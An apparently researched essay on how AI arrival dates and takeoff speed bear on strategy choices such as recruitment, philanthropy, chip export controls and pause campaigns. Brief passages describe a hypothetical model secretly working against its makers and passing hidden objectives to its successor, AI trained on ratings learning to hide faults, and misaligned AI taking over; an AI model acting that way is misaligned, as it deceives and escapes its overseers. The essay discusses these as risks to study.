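If the younger of Wentworth's two recruits will start contributing five years after the older one, the younger has to be 4% more productive to be the better choice when the median is 100 years away, and 12% more productive when it is 30 years away. Nobody can predict a researcher's productivity that accurately, so Wentworth is right that the difference between 30 and 100 years shouldn't affect the decision.

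If the median is 10 years away, the younger recruit has to be 41% more productive. That could change some decisions, though probably not many, because promising people can turn out to differ in productivity by much more than that. If the median is 3 years away, the younger recruit has to be more than three times as productive, and many sensible training plans would not meet that requirement. The date matters more for work that takes ten years to pay off, which has to be twice as good if the median is 10 years away but only 26% better if it is 30 years away.

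Forethought describes a similar pattern. It judges outreach to high-school and college students much less valuable if AI research is fully automated by 2027 than if that happens by 2035 or 2045, and it doesn't distinguish between the two later dates.

Under the formula, work is worth nothing if AI arrives before it is finished. Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) challenges this assumption. Nesov argues that future AI systems could take over unfinished alignment research, and that the more progress people have made on it, the better they can direct those systems and the less they have to rely on the AI's judgment about what to study. He therefore thinks it is reasonable to work on theory that humans alone would need decades to make useful.

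Readers objected that AI companies control most of the computing power and might not spend it on research their leaders don't respect, and that the AI systems might be too untrustworthy to do alignment research. One reader accepted part of the argument but guessed that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful.

If unfinished work keeps a tenth of its value, the value of the project that delivers 5 units in year 5 rises only slightly, from 2.5 to 2.75. But if there is only a 10% chance that AI has not arrived by then, the value nearly doubles, from 0.5 to 0.95. Nesov's argument therefore matters most to people with very short timelines, who also have the least time to find out whether AI can be trusted with the work.

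### When a five-year project is still worth starting

Ord applies this kind of discount when he takes a fifth off the value of his five-year book. In his interview with Wiblin, he argued that a long project can easily still be the better choice after such a discount if it would otherwise do 10 or even 100 times as much good as the alternative. Wiblin suggested that even a 50% loss is small compared with the differences in value between projects, and Ord agreed.

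If all the benefits come in year five, the project has to be 1.25 times as good as an immediate alternative to make up for a 20% loss, and twice as good to make up for a 50% loss. A project with ten times the impact easily beats the alternative in both cases. It would only tie for someone 90% sure that AI will arrive within five years. In July, Ord described Kokotajlo's median as four years away, with a 10% chance of arrival after 2040, so even Kokotajlo was much less certain than that.

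It is less clear how often people have a project with ten times the impact. Ord says this is not that uncommon, and gives two examples. More than 10,000 people have joined Giving What We Can, the charitable giving organisation he co-founded, in 17 years. AI governance was little more than an idea ten years ago and is now a field whose specialists advise governments. Both examples are successes, so someone considering a similar project should also count the organisations and fields that never grew.

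Ord does allow for failure in another example, where someone has a 50% chance of reaching a senior government post by 2035. His forecast gives a 50% to 80% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by then. If the two are independent, the chance of getting the post in time is 25% to 40%. That could still be a good career plan, but a tenfold advantage would shrink to between 2.5 and 4 times.

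Another reason to prefer quick projects, from Greenblatt's comment, is that work has more leverage if AI arrives soon. Ord conceded that he had perhaps focused too much on the chance that early arrival makes a project pointless. In the earlier example, suppose each unit of benefit counts double if AI arrives within five years. The project that delivers 1 unit a year is then worth 4.5 instead of 3.5. The one that delivers everything at the end of year 5 is still worth 2.5, because it achieves nothing if AI arrives before then. To match the quick project, it would now have to deliver 1.8 times as much benefit, up from 1.4.

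Ord replied that this matters more for some people than others. A theorist working on AI safety may go off in an unproductive direction if the deadline seems distant, while someone working their way up in government has short-term goals to meet. He objects mainly to blanket advice, such as that everyone should only do work that could have a demonstrable effect within 12 months. Wiblin hadn't heard anyone go quite that far.

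Ord also suspects that people avoid long projects because they imagine how they would feel if AI arrived too early. An author whose finished manuscript was still at the publisher when AI arrived would feel like a "chump", even if writing the book had been the best choice given what they knew at the start.

### Misusing the median

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, says she has seen people abandon projects that might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for something faster that usually turns out to be worse. They make the cruder mistake of treating their median date for AI's arrival as a deadline, and assume that a project has no value if it finishes later. This ignores both the good the project does before that date and the even chance that AI arrives after it.

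For example, suppose a project delivers 1 unit in each of years 2 to 5 and another 4 units in year 6. Using the earlier probabilities, and a 0.4 chance that AI has not arrived by the end of year 6, the median is year 5. The project's expected value is 4.2, of which 2.6 comes by the end of year 5. Someone who counts only projects finished by the median would value it at zero, because it finishes in year 6. If they drop it, look for a replacement and then deliver 1 unit a year in years 3 to 5, the expected value is 1.8, so the replacement would have to be more than twice as productive to justify the switch.

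Elmore reports her own impressions, so it is hard to know how common the mistake is. Switching can also be right. If new evidence cut the chance of getting past year 2 to one in ten, the project would lose most of its value, and almost any useful work that could finish within a year would be better.

She recommends choosing work that doesn't depend on the exact date, such as campaigning for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced AI. A pause campaign may also take years, so it faces the same risk of coming too late. But if it succeeds, it postpones the arrival date and gives every other slow project more time to produce results. The formula omits this benefit because its arrival probabilities are fixed.

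## Which policies, budgets and plans change with the date

Elmore's advice to choose work that doesn't depend on the exact date assumes that there is plenty of such work. Miles Brundage argued in July 2022 that there is. He accepted that people should act differently if AGI were one year away rather than a hundred, but he thought the right actions were mostly the same across the range of dates he considered reasonable.

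Brundage wanted AI developers to agree on better norms about which research to publish, and assess and manage the risks of their systems more rigorously. He wanted them to talk to each other more, so that each company didn't have to work out the same safety measures from scratch. He also wanted governments to start regulating AI seriously, competent and well-intentioned people to take jobs in companies and governments, and researchers to do more basic work on safety and policy.

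Brundage thought the date hardly mattered because existing AI systems already justified all this work. A company that assesses today's model carefully prevents some harm now and gains practice and habits it can apply to the next model. The same goes for raising awareness. Advocates once had to ask people to imagine AGI, but by 2022 Brundage thought they could make the case with existing systems, which were alarming enough.

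One commenter thought research on timelines was even less useful than Brundage did, but still rejected much of his list. The commenter believed that regulation might do harm, that most attempts to place safety-minded people in AI companies had probably already done harm, and that the priority was to find any realistic way of aligning AGI. Brundage replied that he should have separated the actions that look good on his own view of AI from those that every reasonable person would support. The two disagreed about what to do but not about the date, as critics of the focus on timelines would expect.

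Another reply raised a stronger objection to Brundage's argument. Its author agreed that the broad goals hardly depend on timelines but said that many specific actions do, and reported saying "it all depends on AI timelines" about once a week in conversations about careers or recruitment. For example, "start regulating AI" is good advice for almost any arrival date, but an official who follows it may still have to choose between a voluntary testing agreement that begins this year and a much stronger law that takes effect in 2032. The better choice depends on whether AI is likely to arrive before 2032.

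### Knowing in advance and being present

Brundage also argued that advance knowledge helps less than people expect. He started from David Collingridge's dilemma about the social control of technology. When a technology is new, people don't know enough about its effects to control it well, but if they wait, it becomes much harder to change. Collingridge recommended moving step by step, with measures that governments can reverse.

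Brundage thought forecasting could help somewhat, because it supplies some of the missing information early, but his own experience made him doubtful. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues at OpenAI were confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images, because they knew about projects under way there and elsewhere. He says this didn't help them prepare very much. Each new system carried some risks that nobody could have anticipated, so somebody still had to examine it. They also had to coordinate with other organisations and alert people who had ignored the earlier forecasts. Brundage concluded that having an impact often requires being present when a system appears.

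This is good evidence that a forecast can't replace the people who respond to a new system, but weaker evidence that the date doesn't matter, because those people have to be in place before the system arrives. Brundage and his colleagues already had jobs at OpenAI, but a student deciding whether to apply for such a job now or in five years needs some idea of when the important systems will appear.

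Collingridge's own remedy also takes time. A legislature that revises its rules every two years gets about five attempts if transformative AI is ten years away, but only one if AI is two years away. With only one attempt, the legislature has much more reason to adopt strict rules at the start, because it may not get a chance to correct rules that are too weak.

Brundage said that realistic examples of policies that should differ substantially between reasonable timelines would change his mind. He considered it reasonable to think that AGI would probably arrive this century but probably not in the next few years. Lifland and colleagues no longer hold that view, but Ord, whose median is 2038, still does. The very early dates that Brundage set aside as extreme are now within the normal range of disagreement among forecasters.

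### Is a plan that depends on the date too fragile?

Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, makes a stronger claim than Brundage. She thinks a plan that is sensitive to every small change in the forecasts is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. Someone who changes strategy whenever a company releases a more capable model should have allowed for such models from the start. She accepts that a careful estimate can be useful for planning one's own work and reaching new audiences.

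She gives the pause she campaigns for as an example of a robust action, one that stays good across a wide range of arrival dates. She argues that a pause would still make sense if AI advanced faster than expected, because the case for it doesn't depend on exactly how far AI has come since GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Michael Dickens agreed in a comment on her post. He thinks forecasts will always have a good chance of being wrong, and that an international treaty to slow AI down would work in more possible futures than any other plan.

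But a plan can depend on the date and still be the best available. In the earlier example with three actions, training researchers was the best choice until the chance of an early arrival rose above 56%. Someone who switched to technical work at that point would be responding sensibly to the evidence.

Elmore's rule works better for small updates, because switching plans has downsides. Benjamin Todd replied to her that people shouldn't adjust their plans from month to month. But he thought timelines had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 that many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, should check whether their plans still made sense.

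A pause campaign also involves choices that depend on timing. The commenter calebp wrote that anyone running one would need to know whether alarming accidents are likely before people lose control of AI, and how to prepare for them. They would also need to decide how quickly to spend their money and their volunteers' time. If progress is slow, the public may get used to each new system and never become alarmed.

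David Kristoffersson raised an argument he attributed to Carl Shulman, that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one later, when AI is improving fastest and a pause would do the most good. Elmore answered that trying to pick the perfect moment is too clever. She thinks people need time to get used to the idea, and that an accident will build support for a pause mainly if they have already heard that a pause could prevent such accidents. Another commenter cited research showing that American presidents tend to gain influence when they pass laws. That research is about successes, so it isn't evidence of what happens to a campaign that spends ten years asking for a pause and doesn't get one.

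If Elmore is right about public support, campaigners should start now regardless of when AI arrives, and the date affects only how fast they need to work. If Shulman's worry is justified, they should hold back some effort when they think AI is far away. Elmore's claim that a pause campaign is robust to timelines therefore depends on a disputed prediction about politics.

An action that is robust to the date can still be a mistake for other reasons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) modelled the best time to develop superintelligence, considering only the interests of people who already exist. For many of the inputs he tried, the best strategy was to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also warned that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Someone who gives future generations a lot of weight might reject his conclusion, but over values,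 which have little to do with the arrival date.

### Purchases whose size depends on the date

Shulman gave Brundage a different kind of counterexample. Some ways of influencing AI are so expensive that they could use up nearly all the money available to effective altruists. In 2022 he thought AI laboratories and chip production could each absorb tens of billions of dollars a year, and American political campaigns could absorb billions. Paying to keep a preferred laboratory at the leading edge could by itself use all the movement's money.

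He argued that the most a funder should pay for purchases like these is proportional to the chance that the result gets used. Suppose that a large stake in a leading laboratory would do $20 billion worth of good if AGI arrived within ten years, and none otherwise. A funder who thinks AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by then should pay up to $8 billion, while one who thinks the chance is 20% should pay up to $4 billion. If the stake costs $6 billion, only the first should buy it.

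Shulman also pointed out that AI timelines reduce the value of work that has nothing to do with AI. The same discount applies as for slow AI projects, so a technology that takes 30 years to have its effect is less than half as important if the median date for AGI is 20 years away. That could change how a foundation divides its money between AI and other causes. Shulman mentioned biosecurity, where funders compare spending on protective equipment and better disease detection with spending the same money on AI.

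Brundage conceded that funding a laboratory or buying computing power could be more sensitive to timelines than the policy work on his list, and said that if he rewrote his post he would include this as a prominent counterexample. But he thought that funding a laboratory could still make sense if AGI were further off, because the laboratory could influence norms, policy and public attitudes in the meantime. If it was a bad idea, he expected the reason to be something other than timelines, such as intensifying competition between developers.

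Wentworth considered buying all the chips, or the companies that make them. He guessed that if someone bought all the chips, chip companies would raise prices within months and increase production within about two years. If someone bought the companies, he guessed that new ones would enter the market within about five years. Since control would last five years at most, he concluded that the idea becomes attractive only if AI is about that close. He doubted an argument he had heard that replacing Taiwan's whole chip industry would take decades, and he also doubted that anyone would buy all of it.

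Wentworth is probably right that the purchase is only useful for a few years, but the difference between a median of 10 years and one of 30 still matters to a buyer, because those medians imply different chances that AI arrives within the next five years. If AI has the same chance of arriving each year, as in the earlier table of slow and fast projects, the chance that it arrives within five years is 29% with a 10-year median and 11% with a 30-year median. By Shulman's rule, a buyer with the 10-year median should be willing to pay 2.7 times as much as a buyer with the 30-year median. The two would be willing to pay the same amount only if both were sure that AI would not arrive within five years.

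The date also matters for ordinary investments. Forethought's research note *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* concludes that investing in today's leading AI companies is most valuable if AI research is fully automated by 2027, because a later date, such as 2035 or 2045, leaves more time for a crash in AI investment or for new companies to overtake the current leaders.

### Chip export controls

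Governments face such decisions too. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the Trump administration has decided to loosen those restrictions. Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". He and Tal Feldman wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that many choices about chip exports depend largely on whether superintelligence is imminent. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* uses their point to defend the administration. It argues that controls must balance America's lead in AI against other interests, such as American companies' share of the world market, and that poorly designed controls have often backfired.

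The International Center for Law and Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* also calls the debate over timelines "fundamental". If transformative AI is two or three years away, controls could limit what China can deploy when it matters most. If it is ten or more years away, China has time to replace the chips it cannot buy. Ord writes that by 2035 Chinese companies will have had 13 years to build their own chip industry, and that the controls may have helped them get ahead. He says the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls but focused on earlier dates.

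This is the kind of example Brundage asked for, because it concerns a real policy and both sets of dates are within a reasonable range. A near date favours keeping the controls, while a later one strengthens the case for loosening them. However, Sullivan and Feldman's question is a little broader than the date. They contrast acceleration towards superintelligence with a plateau, so their answer also depends on how capable AI eventually becomes.

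In *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, David Manheim argued that policies on chip production achieve little whenever AI arrives. If AI is coming soon, it is too late to change who makes the chips, and if it is coming later, the countries that gain most will be those that use AI best. After a discussion with readers, he added that export controls probably do matter, even if production policies don't.

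The readers mainly pointed out that different controls take different amounts of time to work. One estimated that a ban on selling chips affects a country's AI systems within one or two years, while a ban on selling chipmaking machines takes several years to reduce production and another year or two to affect AI. A government that expects transformative AI in two years should therefore care mainly about sales of finished chips. A government that expects it in ten years also has to consider chipmaking machines and the risk that China learns to build its own. Another reader, who works on chip policy, objected to dividing the future into short and long timelines, because controls could matter throughout the decade to 2035 and leave America with an advantage afterwards.

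### Companies or governments

Siméon Campos wrote the most detailed reply to Brundage soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. He compared a world where AGI arrives before 2030 (then five to ten years away) with one where it arrives 15 to 20 or more years later. He argued that people working on AI governance should do different things in each.

Campos expected that if AGI arrived before 2030, one of fewer than 15 existing organisations would build it, and he doubted that national governments would act strongly enough in time. He therefore recommended working with the companies, for example by persuading their researchers to take safety more seriously. If AGI came later, he expected more companies and some governments to have joined the race, and China to have a better chance of leading it. In that case he preferred working with governments and building a community of AI safety researchers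 in China. Forethought gives the same advice about China for the same reasons.

Campos also thought that people should accept more risk if AGI is near. Suppose a funder wants a particular organisation to exist, but the available founders are good rather than ideal. The funder could wait a couple of years for better founders if AGI is 20 years away, but it may be better to fund the available ones if AGI is only a few years away.

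Campos gave a percentage for each recommendation. His 75% for working with companies, for example, meant he was 75% confident that such work is more promising if AGI arrives early than if it arrives late. But someone choosing between working with companies and working with governments needs to know which is better for a given arrival date. Work with companies could be more valuable if AGI arrives before 2030 than if it arrives later, and still be less valuable than work with governments in both cases. One commenter made the related complaint that the percentages don't show how much the value of each strategy changes.

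A second commenter objected to comparing two timelines, arguing that people should consider a whole distribution of dates. Moving someone's median by two years changes the chance of AGI by any particular year by only a few percentage points. The commenter was especially worried about high-risk plans, which tend to look good only to people who are too sure of the date. Campos agreed that large funders should plan for the whole distribution. He thought that individuals and small organisations lacked the resources to do so, and would do better to choose a year by which to solve their part of the problem.

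Others thought Campos underestimated governments. One compared AI to cyber weapons, which the major states fund and direct even though private contractors largely develop them. The same critic pointed out that the European Union was already preparing requirements for general-purpose AI. Campos answered that only very strong rules, such as strict conditions on how companies train models, would do much to prevent a catastrophe, and that national governments were unlikely to impose them.

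One of Campos's recommendations is now outdated, even for someone who still expects AGI before 2030. He advised against publicising the dangers of AGI if it was coming soon, because governments that learned how powerful it was might join the race. But he added that this applied only while governments knew little about AGI, and a former national security adviser now writes about superintelligence in *Foreign Affairs*.

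### Whom to recruit and whom to persuade

The commenter who said that "it all depends on AI timelines" gave recruitment as an example. If AGI is close, people building the AI safety community should look for very promising technical researchers. If it is moderately distant, developing the field of AI policy makes more sense, because careers there take longer to have their main effect. If it is far away, they have time to promote much broader ideas, such as concern for the long-term future. Similarly, Campos would concentrate on senior researchers and highly motivated young people if AGI were coming before 2030, and on general community building if it were coming later.

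Recruitment is worthwhile in all three cases, as Brundage could point out, but a recruiter has to decide whom to invite, and a programme for undergraduates is of little use to experienced engineers.

Recruiting for the wrong date does more harm if AI arrives early than if it arrives late. Experienced researchers can work on other problems in the meantime if AI turns out to be 15 years away, but most undergraduates will not have finished training if it arrives in two. Forethought argues more generally that people doing work aimed at early arrival can turn to other work if AI comes later, though it adds that some work aimed at later dates can't be postponed without loss.

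tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, the Multiplier post about the master's degree in public policy, makes a similar comparison among investments in the future. The degree is fairly flexible, since it helps in almost any world where the important decisions come after 2028. Research designed for a distant arrival is riskier, because it has to guess what AI development will look like by then.

Political work depends more specifically on who is president when transformative AI arrives. Commenting on Elmore's post, OscarD pointed out that someone who wants influence within one American party should favour the Republicans more strongly the more likely AI is to arrive before January 2029. He gives the Democrats about a 50% chance of holding the presidency after that. On those assumptions, a 10% chance that AI arrives before the next inauguration implies a 55% chance that a Republican will be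 president at the time. That chance rises to 64% with Kokotajlo's earlier figure of 28% for the current term, and to at least 82% with the highest of the November forecasts, which gives AI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

These numbers matter most to people who have yet to build a network in either party. An experienced Democratic staff member would lose many contacts by switching and would probably still achieve more by staying. The date also affects donors. In Forethought's example, candidates for state office or junior national posts are a better investment if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because they have time to reach more powerful positions.

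The date can also affect what campaigners say. In a comment on Elmore's post, tlevin asked whether the people who make the most important decisions about AI will still remember what anyone said in 2025. If they won't, research and training become more attractive than public statements. Ord thinks people who take later dates seriously should be less willing to compromise their values to please the current leaders of companies and governments. Ord also thinks they should avoid statements that will discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for ten years.

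Some policies are the same across a range of dates. Manheim argued that if a country faces 90% unemployment or a threat to human survival, it needs the same policies whether it has five years or seven, even though the politics may differ. Ord, in Wiblin's interview, wanted governments to prepare for an early arrival while also starting on institutions and treaties that may take many years. The date then mostly affects how much effort goes to each, as it does with a funder's budget.

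### How fast to spend

Philanthropists have to decide how much of their money to spend now and how much to invest for later. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a simple model of this choice, in which money grows while a funder waits. Under this model, a funder should spend nothing on research yet if AGI is very unlikely this decade. If the median date is within a few decades, the funder should spend about 3% of capital a year, which was the peak rate for a median of around 2050, a date the author took from surveys of researchers. If the median date passes without AGI, the funder should slow spending again.

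Cook and Corlouer recommended spending at least 5% a year, and found that in most cases the best schedule was 5% to 15% better than spending only the interest. Their model also includes the difficulty of AI safety and how quickly extra research becomes less useful, so the date alone doesn't explain why their rate is higher.

Their model also allows for a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI arrives from which the funder learns exactly how much time remains. The funder then spends all its remaining money before the arrival. If funders could count on such a warning, they would have less need for forecasts now. But a funder who waited for the alarm might find few good ways to spend so much money so quickly.

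### Eight actions at three dates

The table applies these arguments to three cases, in which someone in December 2026 is fairly confident that transformative AI will arrive in about 2, 10 or 30 years. The choice changes if a different action or target becomes best. The size changes if the same action should get more or less money or effort, and the urgency changes if people should do the same thing but have less time to do it.

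Whether an action changes with the date depends largely on how broadly someone describes it. "Recruit people" would be the same at every date, but the choice of whom to recruit, which the table covers, may change. Brundage's claim holds up better for the general goals he listed than for the decisions people make in pursuing them. Asterisks mark entries inferred from the arguments above, and the people or organisations in the last column support the other entries.

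| Action | 2 years | 10 years | 30 years | What changes | Argued by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks of AI systems | Do it now* | Do it now | Do it now | Urgency* | Brundage |
| Campaign for a pause | Start now | Start now | Start now | Urgency; perhaps size* | Elmore |
| Seek stronger safety practices | Mainly through companies | More through governments | More through governments* | Choice | Campos |
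| Restrict chip exports to China | Keep controls | Controls may backfire | Weaker case for controls* | Choice | International Center for Law and Economics; Ord |
| Buy chips or chip companies | Consider very large sums | Much smaller sums* | Smaller still* | Size | Shulman; Wentworth |
| Recruit people to AI safety | Researchers who can contribute soon | Students and policy specialists | Broad community building | Choice | Campos; Forethought |
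| Build influence in one US party | Favour Republicans | Little reason to favour either | Little reason to favour either* | Choice | OscarD |
| Spend philanthropic capital | Spend it all before arrival | More than 3% a year* | About 3% a year | Size | Cook and Corlouer; *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* |

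## Takeoff speed as the more important variable

Whenever AI reaches human level, it could advance quickly or slowly after that. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) traces most of the remaining disagreement about the danger of AI to different expectations about this speed. Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the speed also affects what people worried about catastrophe should do now.

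### How to measure a takeoff

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* measured takeoff speed by the time between AGI and superintelligence. Both terms are vague, so two forecasters who expect the same events can predict different takeoff speeds. Suppose both expect superintelligence in 2034. One counts a fairly limited system due in 2027 as AGI and predicts a seven-year takeoff. The other reserves the term for a system due in 2033 and predicts a one-year takeoff. Cotra thinks this happens in practice, because people with the shortest timelines tend to use less demanding definitions of AGI.

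Takeoff speed is easier to define in terms of economic growth. In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At its current growth rate of about 3% a year, world output takes more than 20 years to double. Doubling in four years requires 19% growth a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be much faster than any growth the world economy has sustained.

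Cotra prefers to look at physical technology. She takes the average pace of progress over roughly the past 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress at that pace would happen in one calendar year.

These measures can produce different results for the same future. In the Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and estimates how long several later developments will take.

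| Time from AGI until | 25% chance of less than | 50% chance of less than | 75% chance of less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | No estimate |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI with its own labs and factories could achieve a century of technological progress in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
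| Humans have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wants to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

On his median estimates, AI surpasses human geniuses six years before human-level AI takes over half of office work. The takeoff would look slow to an economist watching employment but fast to a researcher at an AI company.

### Who will do the alignment work

Shlegeris compares what the world will look like just before AGI in a slow takeoff and a fast one. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI is already a very big deal by then. Many alignment problems will have appeared in systems that can't cause a catastrophe, and companies will have many people working on them because faulty products are bad for business. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is today, so people who already worry about catastrophe should expect to do most of the alignment research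 themselves.

Expected takeoff speed affects which projects safety researchers should choose. Researchers who expect a fast takeoff can pick an important technical problem and try to solve it. Those who expect a slow one also have to predict what industry will do without them and look for the parts it will neglect. Debate, for example, is a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge their answers. Shlegeris came to think that companies would try simple versions of debate anyway, because the idea is fairly obvious, and that it would be more useful to work out where such methods stop working. Two researchers who agree on when advanced AI will arrive could therefore still choose different projects if they disagree about takeoff speed.

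One reader accepted the distinction but doubted that a slow takeoff would make the danger more obvious. The reader argued that training AI on human ratings rewards it for hiding faults that the raters would dislike, and that companies fix only the problems customers notice, so the most successful products will be those whose faults are hardest to see. Someone replied that many people had recognised that Facebook's news feed was maximising clicks at their expense, and predicted that small AI catastrophes would also alert people to the danger. The first reader thought the example supported the opposite conclusion, since Facebook changed its feed after people complained.

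Another reader argued that early research is valuable even in a slow takeoff. If the takeoff lasts ten years and the research needs eleven, hiring thousands of people at the start may not help, because some steps have to be done in sequence. Developers everywhere then have to learn and accept the results, which can also take years.

Long before this exchange, Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised safety researchers to focus on a fast takeoff, even if it is less likely than a slow one. This advice makes forecasts of takeoff speed less useful to researchers. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow takeoff to attract perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before it, and to let researchers study something close to the system they had to make safe. Extra work today therefore makes a much bigger difference if the takeoff is fast.

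For example, suppose a slow takeoff brings 100 times as much safety work as a fast one, and each doubling of the total does the same amount of good. An extra project is then 100 times as valuable in a fast takeoff. A researcher should prepare for a fast takeoff whether they give it a 10% or a 60% chance. Even at 10%, the expected value of preparing for a fast takeoff is 10 (10% of 100), compared with 0.9 (90% of 1) for a slow one. They should switch only if the chance falls below about 1%. Takeoff speed greatly affects how much the work matters here, but learning more about it rarely changes which work to do, which is what critics of timelines say about dates.

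The example assumes that work on each case is equally likely to succeed. If almost nothing done today could help in a fast takeoff, the 100-fold advantage would shrink or disappear. When a reader raised this, one of the two authors answered that the adjustment should be modest, because nobody has robust evidence about how hard the problem is.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also advised people to make a slow takeoff more likely whenever possible. That advice can favour designs that safety researchers would otherwise avoid. For instance, AI modelled closely on the brain might be hard to understand, but for the same reason it might also be worse at improving itself quickly.

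### Cotra's three pictures

To compare views of takeoff, Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in her list of fields. She then describes what people with different views expect to happen next.

In the fast-takeoff scenario, AI takes over AI research, each improvement speeds up the next, and within months AI far exceeds human ability. Physical technology hardly changes during those months, but the new AI then invents in months, weeks or days what would have taken people centuries.

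The slow picture has the same feedback, but besides improving software, AI has to automate the physical work of making chips, power plants and everything else it depends on. Progress is more gradual, and people see its effects in the physical world before AI can replace scientists completely. It still takes only years to reach a world that would look like science fiction to us.

Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect no takeoff at all. They think AI will speed up research modestly, or only keep it from slowing as discoveries get harder.

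The three pictures have very different military implications. A country's lead in technology is roughly its lead in AI multiplied by the pace of progress. If AI only doubles that pace, a six-month lead in AI becomes a one-year lead in technology, which rarely decides a war. At 100 years of progress per calendar year, the same six months becomes a 50-year lead. Cotra thinks a lead of centuries would probably let one country impose its will on all the others. This assumes the leader can turn designs into weapons before its rivals steal them or attack.

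Takeoff speed also affects what misaligned AI could do. To kill everyone and survive, AI systems would need a way to kill people and a way to run factories and power supplies without human workers. In a fast takeoff, they could invent both almost at once. If there is no takeoff, they would depend on human workers for a long time.

The case for slowing AI down also depends on takeoff speed. Cotra would gladly accept a delay that gave people a year or two to get used to the technology of 2100 before facing that of 2200. But if AI adds half a percentage point to economic growth, a delay mostly postpones ordinary benefits.

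Cotra's essay is about takeoff speed, but she writes that the disagreement is "secretly still mostly about timelines". Many people who aren't worried expect AGI very soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the world. Takeoff speed describes how long that transformation takes once AGI arrives. Critics of timelines can point out that knowing when AGI arrives resolves little of this disagreement, while defenders can answer that people are still arguing about a date, the one by which AGI will have transformed the world.

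How much an arrival date captures depends on the milestone. Ord defines AI as transformative once it is doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 but no takeoff therefore has a very late timeline for transformative AI, or thinks it will never come. The date of transformative AI reflects whether someone expects a takeoff, but not how fast they expect it to be. A fast and a slow takeoff could pass Ord's threshold in the same year and then require different preparations.

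### Four dangers that don't need an explosion

Ord doubts that takeoff will be fast. In his interview with Wiblin, he distinguished two versions of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. In the older version, a single program rewrites its own code and becomes superintelligent before anyone can intervene. In the more gradual version happening now, thousands of people work alongside AI systems that write code and run simple experiments, and those systems may later take over more of the research.

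Ord thinks coding may not be what limits progress. Researchers also have to choose experiments, notice which conceptual problems matter and invent new designs, and he hasn't seen AI do these things well. Even if AI replaced researchers completely, progress might level off as the problems became more complex. He still considers an intelligence explosion credible, and he describes four ways in which even a temporary acceleration could be dangerous.

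AI may speed up programming more than it speeds up alignment research or policy. Researchers and policymakers would then be less prepared for each new level of capability.

A misaligned model could also pass its aims on to the models it designs, so one failure could affect every later model. Ord imagines GPT-8 secretly working against its makers while it designs GPT-9, and giving GPT-9 the same objectives.

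A fast takeoff could deprive society of warnings. People learned to live with cars and guns partly by seeing what weaker versions did. If AI made five years of progress in one, it might not cause the moderate failures that would have persuaded governments to act or companies to fix their systems. Shlegeris sees such warnings as the main advantage of a slow takeoff.

The leading company could also pull far ahead. When progress is steady, a company that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. But if the leader begins to make five years of progress per year while its rival continues at the old pace, the gap grows to five years after 12 months. Companies that expect this have more reason to race, and the winner may gain far too much power.

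Most of these dangers grow with takeoff speed, but inherited misalignment could happen at any speed once AI does much of the design work. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that people made less than 10% of the decisions about the direction of its research. Checking the models that do this work is therefore worthwhile now, whether or not an intelligence explosion follows.

### Does AI have to spread before it is dangerous?

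The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, developing products and adopting them, and argues that each stage has its own limits. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI users to face similar delays, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

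Later that year, the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI was already spreading quickly, even in cautious professions such as medicine and law, because people could start using a chatbot without waiting for their institutions to change.

Alexander makes a fuller case in Astral Codex Ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs, and AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure, so he guesses 10 years for AI. AI could also remove some of the obstacles to its own adoption. A company that adopts computers has to hire technicians and security experts, but AGI could do that work and train the staff. Alexander considers regulation the best argument for a longer delay, but notes that it has held up the self-driving car company Waymo by only about five years.

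His comparison with computers is rough, and a technology can spread widely without changing much. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its test scores, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the past few years.

But slow adoption protects people only if AI has to spread before it becomes dangerous. In an interview with Patel (2026), Paul Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He argued that a system might be impossible to control or compete with even if it had been trained entirely inside a data centre. Hospitals and factories could still be years away from adopting it.

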